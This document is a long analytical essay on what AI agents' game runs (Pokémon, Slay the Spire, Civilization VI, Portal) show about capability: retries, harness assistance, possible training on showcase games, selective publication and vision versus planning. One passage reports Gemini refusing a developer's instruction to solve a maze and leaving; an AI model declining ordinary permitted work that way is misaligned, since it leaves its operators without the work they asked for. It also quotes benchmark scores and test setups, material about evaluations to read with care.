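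Opus 4.5 later made a real planning mistake. In an area called the Safari Zone, it ignored a set of gold teeth that the player has to trade for the move Strength. The player needs Strength to push the boulders that block Victory Road, the last stretch before the champion. After finishing another dungeon, Opus 4.5 realized what it had missed and quickly went back for the teeth. It deserves credit for noticing the omission, but it could repair the mistake only because the teeth were still there.

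At 230,000 steps, the model had all eight badges and was stuck on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. Viewers had repeatedly given up on the run before the model stumbled on a solution. If just one step in 100,000 had ended the run permanently, the model would have had about a 10% chance of surviving that long. This run is the strongest example for the critic's argument, because a player that needs so many steps can only get this far where almost nothing is fatal. Whether such persistence is a valuable ability is a separate question.

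However, the rules cannot explain why later models did better, because they were equally forgiving to every Claude model that failed. When Claude finally won Pokémon Red in 2026, *on getting unstuck* reported that Claude had gradually improved at memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, with no clear turning point, until it was just good enough to pass the last obstacles. Claude also had some new tools, but in the model above, much of the change was a higher p.

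### Slay the Spire, where death ends the run

The critic's argument is about Pokémon and doesn't extend to games in general. In Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fighting with a deck of cards and adding to it along the way. Damage carries over from one fight to the next, and a player who dies has to restart at the bottom of a new, randomly generated tower. *AlphaDefect* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full run of the sequel covers about 50 floors and takes about 800 decisions with one of its characters.

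Epoch AI used both games for SpireClimb, a benchmark it published in October 2026. The model plays by clicking on the screen, as a person would, for long stretches without help. Its score is the share of runs it wins. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that frontier models could barely beat the game some months earlier and now win over 90% of runs at the easiest setting, but at most 20% at the hardest.

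| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top human players (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, easiest | 98% | – | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | – | 95% |

These figures come from Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, who add that the other models tested won almost none of their runs at the original's hardest setting. Epoch included the sequel because models know so much about the original. The 35% score is higher than Astra's 17% because the sequel's hardest setting is easier, but it is still a large advance on ndwang's Claude runs of early 2026, none of which ended in a win.

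The 98% success rate refutes the idea that language models succeed at long games only when they can retry, because Astra completed run after run in which a single death would have meant failure. An easy setting is still more forgiving, since enemies do less damage and a careless turn loses the player some health instead of ending the run. The hardest setting removes that margin for error and also requires the player to defeat an extra boss, the Heart.

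Misplaced clicks probably explain little of the drop from 98% to 17%, because Astra used the same kind of interface at both settings, though a misplaced click does more harm when there is less room for error.

Win rates understate the gap between Astra and the best players. If all 50 floors of the sequel were equally dangerous, Astra's 35% win rate would mean a 2.1% chance of dying on each floor, and a top player's 95% would mean a 0.1% chance. By this measure, Astra is about twenty times as likely to die on any given floor. In reality, the danger varies greatly between floors. AlphaDefect, a specialist program for the sequel, suffers between 47% and 68% of its losses in the last two fights, depending on the character.

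### Luck, second chances and how to count them

Because Slay the Spire deals cards at random, a player can die without making a mistake or win despite bad decisions. In the gate model, q would then include bad luck as well as error.

Chen and colleagues ran a test that shows roughly how much a retry can raise a win rate. With one character, AlphaDefect had lost 349 runs, 241 of them in the final two fights. They restarted those 241 runs just before the two fights, with the same deck and health but newly drawn random events, and the program won both fights in 98 of them. One free retry at that point would have raised its win rate from 76.7% to about 83% without any change in the program's skill.

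Human players of the original game can give themselves such retries by quitting in the middle of a fight and reopening the game, which returns them to the start of the fight with the same cards coming up in the same order. A test meant to make death final has to prevent this, and Chen and colleagues did not allow it in their results. During tests, AlphaDefect is meant to choose moves using only the information a human player has, although the researchers acknowledge that its look-ahead search still leaks some hidden information.

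How an evaluation counts attempts matters as much as the game's rules. A model that wins 20% of its runs has an 89% chance of winning at least one in ten. If its developer announced only that the model had beaten Slay the Spire at the hardest setting, readers couldn't tell how many of the other nine runs it had lost. SpireClimb avoids this problem by counting every loss.

Specialist programs also get to retry during training. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes an engine that won 90 of 100 runs with one character at the original game's hardest setting, after practising on about 13.8 million games. In *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, Chen and Xie (2026) trained a program by restarting many practice games from positions it had already visited, which they chose according to where it was losing full runs. A death ends a run that counts towards the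 results, but during training it only uses computing time.

These programs are not language models, and their results are not evidence about what Astra can do. They show that winning under unforgiving rules can result from an enormous number of earlier failures. Without a very good simulator, a company can't let an agent learn to be careful by sending 13.8 million payments to the wrong account. Epoch AI uses Earthborne Rangers to test whether language models improve from a much smaller number of games.

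### A threat noticed too late in Civilization

Slay the Spire is unforgiving but short. When Chen and Xie had a language model play a text version of the sequel, a game took a median of 2.2 hours and 395 decisions, far fewer than Opus 4.5's 230,000 steps. Civilization VI, a strategy game in which the player runs a country against rivals, is both long and unforgiving. One game in *CivBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Civilization VI, lasts over 300 turns and takes thousands of actions.

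*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (LW, 2026) describes a game in which an agent was well ahead by the midpoint. It had the dominant trade network, alliances on every border, and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, French culture had spread into every city on the map, which can win the game for France. By the time the agent noticed, it could no longer stop this peacefully. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, but not through a cultural victory.

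The cultural threat built up while the agent failed to check on it and its rival kept playing, rather than coming from a single fatal attempt of the kind that q represents. In Pokémon, by contrast, the champion waits indefinitely. Many real tasks are closer to Civilization in this respect, because a customer may leave or a deadline may pass while an agent makes no progress.

One game proves little, but *CivBench* reports the same weakness more generally. Agents consistently monitored the game state too little, even though they had tools for inspecting it, and failed to follow through on commitments. A critic of Pokémon as a benchmark could fairly argue that a game without rivals or deadlines would never expose this kind of failure.

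### Which work can be undone

The objection also depends on real tasks being less forgiving than games. Chen and colleagues compare Slay the Spire to logistics, portfolio construction and treatment planning, in which "a single mistake can ruin the outcome". That is true of some decisions in these fields, but an investor can usually sell a bad holding at a loss, and a doctor can often change a prescription.

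Much paid work is about as forgiving as Pokémon. Programmers keep their code under version control, which stores earlier versions, so an agent that breaks a program can restore yesterday's copy and try again. Automated tests can show within minutes whether the new attempt works. If retries make success in Pokémon unimpressive, then fixing a bug on the thirtieth attempt should be just as unimpressive. But an employer will mostly care that the bug is fixed and how much the attempts cost.

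Other actions are difficult or impossible to undo. A bank often cannot recall a payment, and a deleted record is gone if nobody kept a backup. The same job may involve both kinds of action, as when an agent safely rewrites a program many times and then runs it once on the live customer database.

For such jobs, the number of dangerous steps matters more than the total length. Suppose the player again faces 50 gates, with a 20% chance of passing on each attempt. If one attempt in a hundred is fatal at every gate, the player completes the task 9% of the time. If only two of the gates carry that risk, the player completes it 91% of the time. A long run of Pokémon may be reasonable evidence about the other 48 gates, but it is almost no evidence about those two.

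Testers can also make work look less forgiving than it is. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short reports. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help, whereas a new employee would normally get comments on a draft and a chance to revise it.

Games also make failure easier to notice than work does, a difference that gets less attention in this argument. In Pokémon, the player can see at once that an attempt has failed, because the badge doesn't appear or the road stays closed. An agent at work may produce a wrong figure that looks right, and carry on. Version control doesn't help with an error that nobody notices. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2% chance of leaving a hidden mistake, only about 36% of finished jobs would be free of them, however many retries the agent had.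 Hidden mistakes are a stronger reason for caution than the absence of dead ends in games, because they affect reversible work too.

Employers can make work more forgiving by keeping backups, letting the agent practise on a copy of the database, limiting what it may spend, or requiring a person to approve each payment. These measures lower the chance of an irrecoverable error without making the model more capable. Approval changes the agent's job the most, because a person then makes the judgement on which the outcome depends instead of leaving it to the agent.

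## Help from the harness and tuning for showcase games

A manager who approves an agent's payments one by one plainly shares the credit for the result. A programmer who writes a harness shares it less visibly, because a recording of the game mostly shows a model pressing buttons. Critics make three separate charges about what such recordings leave out, and they often treat them as one:

- People adjust the harness until the model wins.
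- Developers train the model on the game.
- Companies publish only the demonstrations that succeed.

Each charge requires different evidence. A dated log of changes to the harness could show that people adjusted it until the model won, especially if the model was stuck before a change and progressed right after it. Only the developer knows for certain what went into a model's training, but outsiders can check for tuning by looking for a jump in performance on one famous game that doesn't appear on similar, obscure ones. Showing that a company publishes selectively would require finding failed attempts that it didn't publish.

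These objections also weaken the evidence in different ways. Adjusting the harness makes the win harder to attribute to the model. A model trained on the game still earns its win, but with a less general ability. Selective publication makes a rare success look typical.

### The Claude and Gemini harnesses of 2025

In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had progressed nearly twice as far in Pokémon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taking about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, posted that the next best model had only three badges, "though with a different agent harness". *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* examined the difference in harnesses and concluded that nobody could tell which model was better.

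The two harnesses had a lot in common. Both gave the model advice on how to play, marked-up screenshots, data from the game's memory, a place for notes and a second copy of the model that criticized the first. They differed in these respects:

| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Coordinates and walkable tiles marked | More detailed text labels |
| Map | No minimap | Minimap in text form |
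| Route-finding | A tool that walks to a chosen tile on the screen | A separate copy of Gemini that works out routes |
| Changes by the developer | Before the stream began | Throughout the run |

The labels and the minimap helped considerably, since both models were bad at reading the screen. According to the article, Claude arguably had the better route-finder. A commenter disagreed, because Claude's tool could only find routes to places on the screen, while Gemini's could cross half a map that the model had already explored.

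Joel Zhang gave Gemini its route-finder on 14 April, in the middle of the run, which got the model through a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. The route-finder was a separate copy of Gemini with instructions to search outwards from the starting tile, one step at a time, until it reached the destination. Zhang also tried just telling Gemini to stay on the maze's floor and solve it, but Gemini refused and left.

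Zhang denied that this was cheating. He said that his changes improved the model's reasoning in general and that he gave it no walkthroughs. He said the closest he had come to a hint was telling Gemini to talk to one character twice to get a key, which the game requires only because of a bug. A route-finder is more general than the solution to one maze, since it works in every maze, but Zhang decided to build it after watching where Gemini got stuck. He, rather than Gemini, worked out what was going wrong and what tool would fix it, which is a large part of agentic capability.

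The charge that people adjusted the harness until the model won is therefore true of Gemini's first run, and Zhang never hid it. He asked viewers not to treat the project as a benchmark and told them that "you can't really make direct comparisons". When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had done so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

That answer makes Zhang's own work look good, but an anonymous hobbyist came to a similar view. *Research Notes* describes the hobbyist's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, all in one harness. The hobbyist was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude under equal conditions. Gemini might have led on the public streams just because it could see one tree that Claude could not.

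### Adding help after each failure

The same hobbyist gave a frank account of how their harness grew. They started with a basic version that David Hershey had released. Claude hardly used the navigation tool, apparently because it couldn't identify the tiles, so the hobbyist printed coordinates on the screenshot. Claude lost track of where it had seen doors and buildings, so they added a tool for attaching permanent labels to places. They coloured the tiles Claude had already visited because it kept wandering over the same ground, and marked impassable tiles in red because it tried to walk through tables. When Claude still went round in circles, they added a second model to point this out.

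Each of these additions followed a failure. None contained the solution to a particular puzzle, and the hobbyist tried to limit the help to things language models aren't built for, such as long-term memory and good vision. But the hobbyist wasn't sure where the limit was, and asked readers whether telling the model to label every doorway was still fair.

The help often didn't work. Claude still used the navigation tool only occasionally, and the coloured tiles did little to change where it went. Letting the models draw their own maps in text probably hurt more than it helped. But one sentence of advice made a clear difference in Viridian Forest. When the hobbyist told Claude to treat the maze as a "depth-first search", a standard method for exploring every branch in turn, Claude made a credible attempt at one before losing confidence just short of the exit.

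These failures are evidence against the view that a sufficiently determined programmer can get any model to the end of the game. A tool helps only if the model can use it, and a model that already understands programming gets more out of a programmer's hint, so the programmer and the model share the credit.

Giving different models the same harness is also difficult. o3 tended to overlook information returned by tool calls, so the hobbyist had to send the game text and screenshot in a separate message. Otherwise o3 would have missed much of what was happening in the game, but the change meant that the harnesses were no longer quite the same.

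### What changed for Claude Opus 4.7

Claude's harness also changed. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got stuck on the boulder puzzles in Victory Road. For the next model, Opus 4.7, Hershey added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for saving screenshots. The harness also began to accept several presses of the A button in one step during menus and dialogue, which made it quicker to run away from wild Pokémon.

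The zoom tool seems to have been added because earlier models had trouble with the floor switches in Victory Road. But Opus 4.7 could see those switches without zooming in, so the tool probably didn't decide the outcome. The saved screenshots helped the model in small ways, such as remembering which building in a town was the Pokémon Center.

Other changes made the game harder for the model. Over time, Hershey had removed the harness's critic, its hints for understanding the pictures and its more general advice on how to play. Nobody has run Opus 4.5 or 4.6 in the harness that Opus 4.7 used, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the model. A rerun would be easy to design, but a full game takes weeks and is expensive.

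Gemini's later runs are better evidence that the models themselves improved. After criticism of the elaborate harness, the project finished Pokémon with progressively weaker harnesses. By about March 2026, Gemini had beaten Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the ready-made route-finder, the helper for boulder puzzles or the precomputed tile data. It could still write Python programs to find routes, but it was now building a tool that Zhang had once built for it. The objection that developers adjust the harness until the model wins doesn't fit these runs, because the model kept winning as help was removed.

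### The Jev run

Jev, which finished Pokémon Red in September 2026, is at the other extreme. It is a "decision model" rather than a language model, and Downing (2026) reported in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that it had "only a list of choices to pick from", took under a week, and got past dead ends with coaching from Claude Opus 5.

Jev's run also relied on a guide. In *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, Christian Mathiesen writes that the model "only knew where to go next because it had a guide". He built the project at Frigade, a company that sells software for guiding users through an app, and his page uses Jev's dependence on the guide as an advertisement. He therefore had a strong reason to emphasize the guide, but he also published the source code, so others can check how much the guide helped.

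Jev therefore won with help. The guide supplied the destination, the harness limited the options Jev chose from, and Claude Opus 5 helped when the run stalled. Downing's headline contrasts this with chatbots that "stalled for months", but Claude had no written guide on its stream and had to choose its own destinations. The comparison is weak evidence of which system is the better agent.

A simple way to measure Jev's contribution would be to keep the same guide and lists of options but pick from each list at random. If a list has four options and one is right, a random pick is right a quarter of the time, which may be enough to eventually finish a game as forgiving as Pokémon. In that case, Jev's contribution would be finishing faster. A second control would remove the guide and the lists and let Jev choose its own button presses, as Claude and Gemini had to do for much of the game. Finishing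 that way would be far stronger evidence of agentic capability.

### Separating the model from the harness

The PokéAgent Challenge, the competition on the opening stretch of Pokémon Emerald, tried to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Karten and colleagues describe each system by the information it receives about the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets on its decisions, and any extra training. They then vary either the model or the harness while keeping the other fixed.

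The choice of model clearly matters even when every model gets the same generous help. In one test, five models played with a custom harness that includes a route-finder and several specialized helpers. Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest, taking about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to beat the first gym. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also beat it every time, but needed between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes. An average person took 1 hour 22 minutes.

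These times depend on the model's speed as well as the quality of its decisions, because the clock kept running during each response. Most Pokémon projects freeze the game while the model thinks. Gemini 3 Flash beat Gemini 3 Pro on time but needed more actions.

Karten and colleagues also put the models into Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which are general harnesses for programming. They gave these agents the map, the state of the player's team and a route-finding tool. The agents still lost track of where they were in the story and made false assumptions about what they had already done. The same models succeeded in the harness built for Pokémon, so a map and a route-finder were not enough. The specialized harness also had a lasting store of knowledge and a helper that checked whether actions had worked.

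Models made almost no progress without a harness, and a harness does nothing without a model, so credit for a win can't be divided between them. Researchers can only measure how performance changes when they change one of the two. The competition did this over a short stretch of one game, but no comparable experiment exists for a whole game.

### What is known about training on Pokémon

The competition's results also show how well game-specific training works. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed the route. The winning team, Heatz, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved them by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task and a reward strengthens whatever worked. The trained networks finished in 40 minutes, about half the average person's time.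 The runner-up used only reinforcement learning. The best entry in which a language model made the decisions took 1 hour 29 minutes.

Such programs can be very small. By February 2025, months before any language model finished a Pokémon game, a small neural network trained with reinforcement learning had beaten Pokémon Red. Its developers tailored the rewards to the game, for example by giving extra reward for exploring a gym until the program had beaten it. *Developer trains a small AI on a single RTX 3080 Ti* (Downing, 2026) describes a developer who trained a model on the same game with one gaming graphics card. That model learned what each button does by predicting what would happen next.

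These programs show that a system can play Pokémon very well and be unable to do anything else, including office work. They also show that an AI company could afford to train a language model on the game, though not that any company did.

"Training on Pokémon" can also mean several things. A model may have read walkthroughs in its training data, as nearly all models have, which requires no special decision by the developer. It may have learned from recordings or transcripts of earlier models playing, and transcripts of a public stream could end up in the training data by accident. Or its developer may have let it practise the game and rewarded it for progress, which would be deliberate tuning for a showcase.

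Karten and colleagues list all the well-known public projects as "zero-shot", meaning that the harness builders did no extra training on the game. Hershey's and Zhang's projects sent screenshots to finished models, but the label can't cover everything Anthropic or Google had done to those models before release.

Suspicion that Anthropic tunes its models for Pokémon goes back to May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 and praised the notes the model kept while playing the game. One observer had "pretty much assumed" that Anthropic had tuned the model for it. Opus 4 turned out to have earned three badges, the same number as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so any training on Pokémon seems to have had little effect.

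The question came up again a year later, when Opus 4.7 won. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had trained it for the game, since a company has good reason to prepare for such a well-publicized test. Another replied that Anthropic would have done so earlier, and that the improvement looked like all the previous ones. The first point is weak, because a year of embarrassing failure would have given Anthropic more reason to train for the game. The second is stronger, because a lot of training on the game should produce a sudden jump, though adding a little more with each generation would look gradual.

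The models' mistakes are stronger evidence, and they make it unlikely that Claude models up to Opus 4.5 were deliberately trained on Pokémon Red. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building, Silph Co., because it treated items on the floor as worthless, and one of those items was the key it needed. A model trained with rewards on the game would have learned very early to pick things up.

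Claude Fable 5 is a less clear case. People who studied the videos of its FireRed run found some evidence that its training data included earlier runs, but not enough to be confident. One of them called it the first reason to suspect this of any model. Qingze Hu's replication found that the model had detailed memory of the plot, but ordinary walkthroughs could also explain that. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 reached the final act of Slay the Spire three times as often as Opus 4.8. This makes it less likely that the model improved only at Pokémon, although Slay the Spire is also famous and Anthropic chose both examples.

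Outsiders could learn more by giving Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 the same vision-only harness and comparing them on FireRed and on several obscure games of similar difficulty. If Fable 5 pulled far ahead in FireRed but only slightly ahead in the others, special training or better recall would probably explain the difference. Outsiders couldn't tell which unless Anthropic said what it trained the models on.

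### What the demonstrations disclosed

Anthropic described the vision-only conditions of the FireRed run clearly enough and showed the whole game in a time-lapse. It also said in the announcement that earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools, but gave no figures for them.

Fable 5's result was much more impressive than the earlier ones, but Anthropic published much less of the evidence behind it. There was no full recording, and Anthropic released only two short, edited videos, one of which it soon took down. The older streams had been public throughout, including the weeks in which nothing happened. An outside observer put Fable 5's playing time at just over 50 hours, compared with about 325 for Opus 4.7 in Pokémon Red.

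This is a reason to want more information, but it doesn't show that Anthropic hid failures. The time-lapse could show the only attempt or the best of twenty. Anthropic could answer much of the charge by publishing the number of attempts, the exact prompt and a complete log, which would cost almost nothing compared with the run.

A hobbyist called CozyBlaze, not OpenAI, set up the best-known game run by GPT-6 Astra, the company's September 2026 model. The game was Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game in which the player gets around by opening linked holes in walls and floors. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model finished with 3,336 tool calls, at a nominal cost of $571.18.

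CozyBlaze disclosed more than Anthropic had. Viewers could watch an edited video of about two hours or recordings of the full 24 hours. The harness paused the game while the model thought, supplied the player's position along with screenshots, and resumed the game to carry out each sequence of moves. CozyBlaze said that many problems remained and that the run shouldn't count as a benchmark. The pauses matter because some puzzles in Portal depend on timing. The run is good evidence that Astra could work out what to do in three-dimensional rooms, but it provides hardly any evidence that Astra could do so as fast as a human player.

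OpenAI didn't run the experiment, so it can't have selected it from among failed attempts. Selection can still happen unintentionally, because many hobbyists try new models on old games, and a technology site will report that a model finished Portal but probably not that another got stuck in the second room.

OpenAI chose to report a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize measured 62.7% on its private games with a standard harness. The two figures could both be correct, since the harness, the set of games or both may explain the difference. But a reader who saw only the announcement would get a very different idea of how the model handles a new game under standard conditions.

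### Harnesses in real work

Defenders of the game runs reasonably answer complaints about harnesses by pointing out that nobody uses a model without one at work either. OpenAI updated its Codex harness together with GPT-6 Astra and reported that the two combined completed web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before. The makers of Devin, a software-writing agent, put Astra into their own harness on the day it launched. Because customers buy the model and harness together, a test of the model alone would not measure the product they use.

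Researchers who study work agents accept this and treat the harness as one more thing to test. *EvoX* (2026) pairs each of six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, with each of six models on 132 tasks, for 4,752 combinations. Each harness keeps its own instructions, tools and error-recovery methods, while the models' settings and budgets stay the same. The main comparison uses the 691 task-model pairs for which all six harnesses produced a valid score.

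In the discussion of Gemini's first win, one participant defended even the changes made during the run, arguing that they reflected real use because companies that use AI also have developers who notice where it makes mistakes and add special handling. But the participant also said that if people make an agent competent by removing one narrow obstacle after another, its competence will be specific to that task and won't carry over to other goals.

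How much that limit matters depends on when the help arrives and how often it gets used. Suppose an agent processing invoices keeps misreading the dates from one supplier. A programmer fixes the harness, and the agent then handles the next 10,000 invoices correctly. The fix came after a failure, but it was worth making because the problem would have kept recurring. Now suppose the agent has to organize a company's move to a new office, a one-time job. If a programmer has to step in at every obstacle, the programmer is doing most of the work the company wanted the agent to do.

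A first playthrough of Pokémon is more like the office move. The runs differ a good deal in how much of the help existed beforehand:

| Run | Help in place at the start | Help added after failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run of Blue | An early version of the harness | Much of it, during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run of Blue | A fixed harness | None during the run, but the harness came out of failures in the same game |
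| Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Marked tiles, notes, zoom, saved screenshots | Some tools followed earlier models' failures in the same game |
| Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Screenshots and notes | None that Anthropic reported |

Zhang changed nothing during Gemini's second run, so the complaint that a person was steering doesn't apply to it. But he had built the harness while watching Gemini fail at the same mazes in the first run. The second run shows that the finished system could play Pokémon Blue, which is what an employer with 10,000 similar invoices to process would want to know. An employer with an unfamiliar job would need to see the same harness tested on a game that Zhang had never watched Gemini play.

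The coding harnesses in the PokéAgent Challenge come closest to such a test. Their developers had built them for other work, and the models using them got lost in Pokémon Emerald. On that evidence, the harnesses people used at work in late 2025 and early 2026 were not enough for a long, unfamiliar task. It also suggests that wins with specialized harnesses overstated what a customer would get.

The Portal run suggests that this had begun to change by September 2026. CozyBlaze paid for it through a subscription to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and described the player as a "general-purpose agent". The parts specific to Portal were apparently a connection to the game, the pause and the player's position. If so, an agent designed mainly for software work finished a long game with little more than a way to see and control it, although the game is famous and has many published solutions.

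## Weak vision that hides or imitates weak planning

CozyBlaze's harness gave GPT-6 Astra the player's position in Portal, and Joel Zhang's gave Gemini a text map. These aids partly make up for models' trouble with images, and critics discount wins that rely on them. But a model that misreads the screen will fail even if its plan is sound. Unlike the other objections, this one implies that a poor result in a game may understate how well the model plans.

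### Three ways to miss a tree

In Pokémon Red, a small tree blocks the path to the gym in Celadon City, and the player has to walk up to it and use the move Cut. If a model keeps walking past the tree, it may be mistaking the tiny image for an ordinary bush. It may be able to see the tree but overlook it because it is searching for an open path. Or it may recognize the tree but have no plan to cut it.

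A viewer sees the same thing each time, a character walking past a tree. The model's written reasoning sometimes helps. If the model writes that there is a small tree to the south and walks on, the fault is probably in its plan. If it doesn't mention the tree, nobody can tell whether it failed to see the tree or ignored it. An experimenter could find out by changing what the model receives:

| Test | Tree not seen | Tree seen but not attended to | No plan to cut it |
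|---|---|---|---|
| Show the screenshot outside the game and ask what is in it | Misses the tree | Names the tree | Names the tree |
| Add "small tree" and its position to each observation as text | Gets in | Probably gets in | Still walks past |
| Tell the model to find the tree near the gym and cut it | Still can't find it | Gets in | Gets in |

The wording of the label matters. "Small tree" only describes the screen, while "tree you can cut" also gives away the plan.

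### Sokoban as a picture and as text

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a cramped warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push into a corner can ruin the puzzle. The researchers behind *LMGAME-BENCH* had models play from screenshots, then replaced the picture with a table that their software read from the game's own data, with entries such as "Box at (2,3)". They also tested a memory aid by itself, which gave the model its recent moves and some written lessons. The scores are averages over three runs:

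| Model | Screenshot | Screenshot and memory aid | Board as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All six models did about equally badly from screenshots. With the board as text, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored four to six times as high, so they could plan much better than their screenshot scores suggested. The memory aid didn't help either of them, which rules out that any extra help would have worked. The three models in the last row stayed at zero, so poor vision can't have been their only problem.

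The table of positions may exaggerate the role of vision, though. It corrects misread squares, but it also gives the coordinates of every object, which a model that reasons in words can use more easily than a picture. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) describes a milder aid that draws grid lines and coordinates on the screenshot but leaves the model to recognize the objects.

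How much text helps also depends on the game. In 2048, where the player slides numbered tiles together, o4-mini's score rose from 97.6 to 117.0 with the board as text, but it reached 115.1 with the memory aid alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower with text than without. In Super Mario Bros., having o3 describe the important parts of the picture made little difference. A model's description can contain misreadings, so it is a poor substitute for the true state of the game.

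Across the benchmark's six games, 40% of the runs without aids failed to beat random moves, compared with 13.3% of the runs with them. A score no better than chance is very weak evidence about planning, because a model that plans well but sees poorly could get the same score as one that plans badly.

Those models were from spring 2025. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar swap with newer models controlling robots, replacing the camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The newer models were evidently using information in the images that the descriptions left out.

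The models may still not have seen well enough. Berman and colleagues also gave them a cursor they could move over the image to find out what was at a given point and how far away it was. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the cursor raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects barely helped. The model seems to have needed exact information about specific points more than a better picture.

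### Games with no pictures

An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing a text-only game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 Infocom text adventures, some of which can take a person over 30 hours. The player reads a description of each place and types commands. Each model played each game once with the official hints and once without, with up to 500 steps per run, and could always see the full history of the run.

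The models still made the kinds of mistakes seen in the Pokémon streams. They believed they had picked up items they hadn't, and they walked in loops. In Zork I, they misremembered where they had dropped a matchbook. In Wishbringer, most of them climbed a cliff and then struggled to get back down, although they only had to reverse the directions still in their history.

None of these mistakes can come from misreading a picture, so poor vision is less likely to explain all the similar wandering in Pokémon. But the text format may cause some of the failures, because a player of Wishbringer has to build the map from sentences, while a screenshot shows part of it at once.

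Small board games avoid this difficulty because a few lines of text can show the whole board. In August 2026, *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* reported that leading models were still unreliable at simple board games, even though a computer can calculate the best move exactly. Models also scored far below an expert human in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, which tests whether they improve at a card game with repeated play. They are given the rulebook, a card database and a map of locations.

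Berman and colleagues also isolated planning by switching off a simulated robot's camera, giving the model a simple map of an L-shaped hallway, and asking it to write out every movement command in advance. Models generally struggled on the first try, but Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even with up to twenty practice runs, and better vision would not have helped them.

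### Results from raw screenshots

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) instead removed every aid. Models received only the raw picture, a short description of the goal and controls, and their own notes. The test covered ten games from the 1990s, including Doom II and Pokémon Crystal, and three of the ten were secret. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each averaged 0.48% completion across the games, reaching only one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land.

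Most of the games kept running while the models thought, so slow responses partly explain the poor results. In a three-game version that paused while the models thought, both models scored 1.6%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because 1.6% reflects the same Kirby checkpoint averaged over three games instead of ten. Zhang and colleagues saw better play in the paused games, but neither model reached a new checkpoint.

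Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero on Pokémon Crystal in this test, around the time it finished the very similar Pokémon Blue on Joel Zhang's stream. The stream's harness must explain much of that gap, but it supplied route-finding and memory as well as a readable map. The test also ended runs that had stopped making progress, whereas the stream ran for 813 hours. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to vision.

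Individual mistakes are more informative. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash mistook a dead enemy for a live one and fired all its ammunition at it. That looks like an awful decision, but it would have been reasonable against a live enemy. In the same game, GPT-4o instead overwrote its notes on where it had been and kept travelling between the same areas.

Some failures had to do with neither vision nor planning. In a Zelda game, the models correctly observed that the exit was at the bottom of the screen, then pressed "down" regardless of where the character was standing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro could locate a simple object, since they clicked on all ten circles in a practice game. When they had to drag circles along a path, Claude managed one of ten and Gemini none. One of the researchers finished all the practice games through the same interface.

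The 0.48% result is from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten FireRed using only vision, so both models must have seen the game well enough to finish it. But FireRed waits for the player's input, so these runs aren't evidence that a model can see and react fast enough for Doom II.

In April 2026, shortly before those reports, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, tested models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games. The models saw screenshots, and the game paused while they thought. The software read the true state of the game only to keep score, which made the scoring exact but gave the models no help. Each player could take at most 100 actions per task:

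| Player | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent | 21.2% | 41.9% |
| Novice human | 55.3% | 64.1% |
| Human who had practised | 77.1% | 82.6% |

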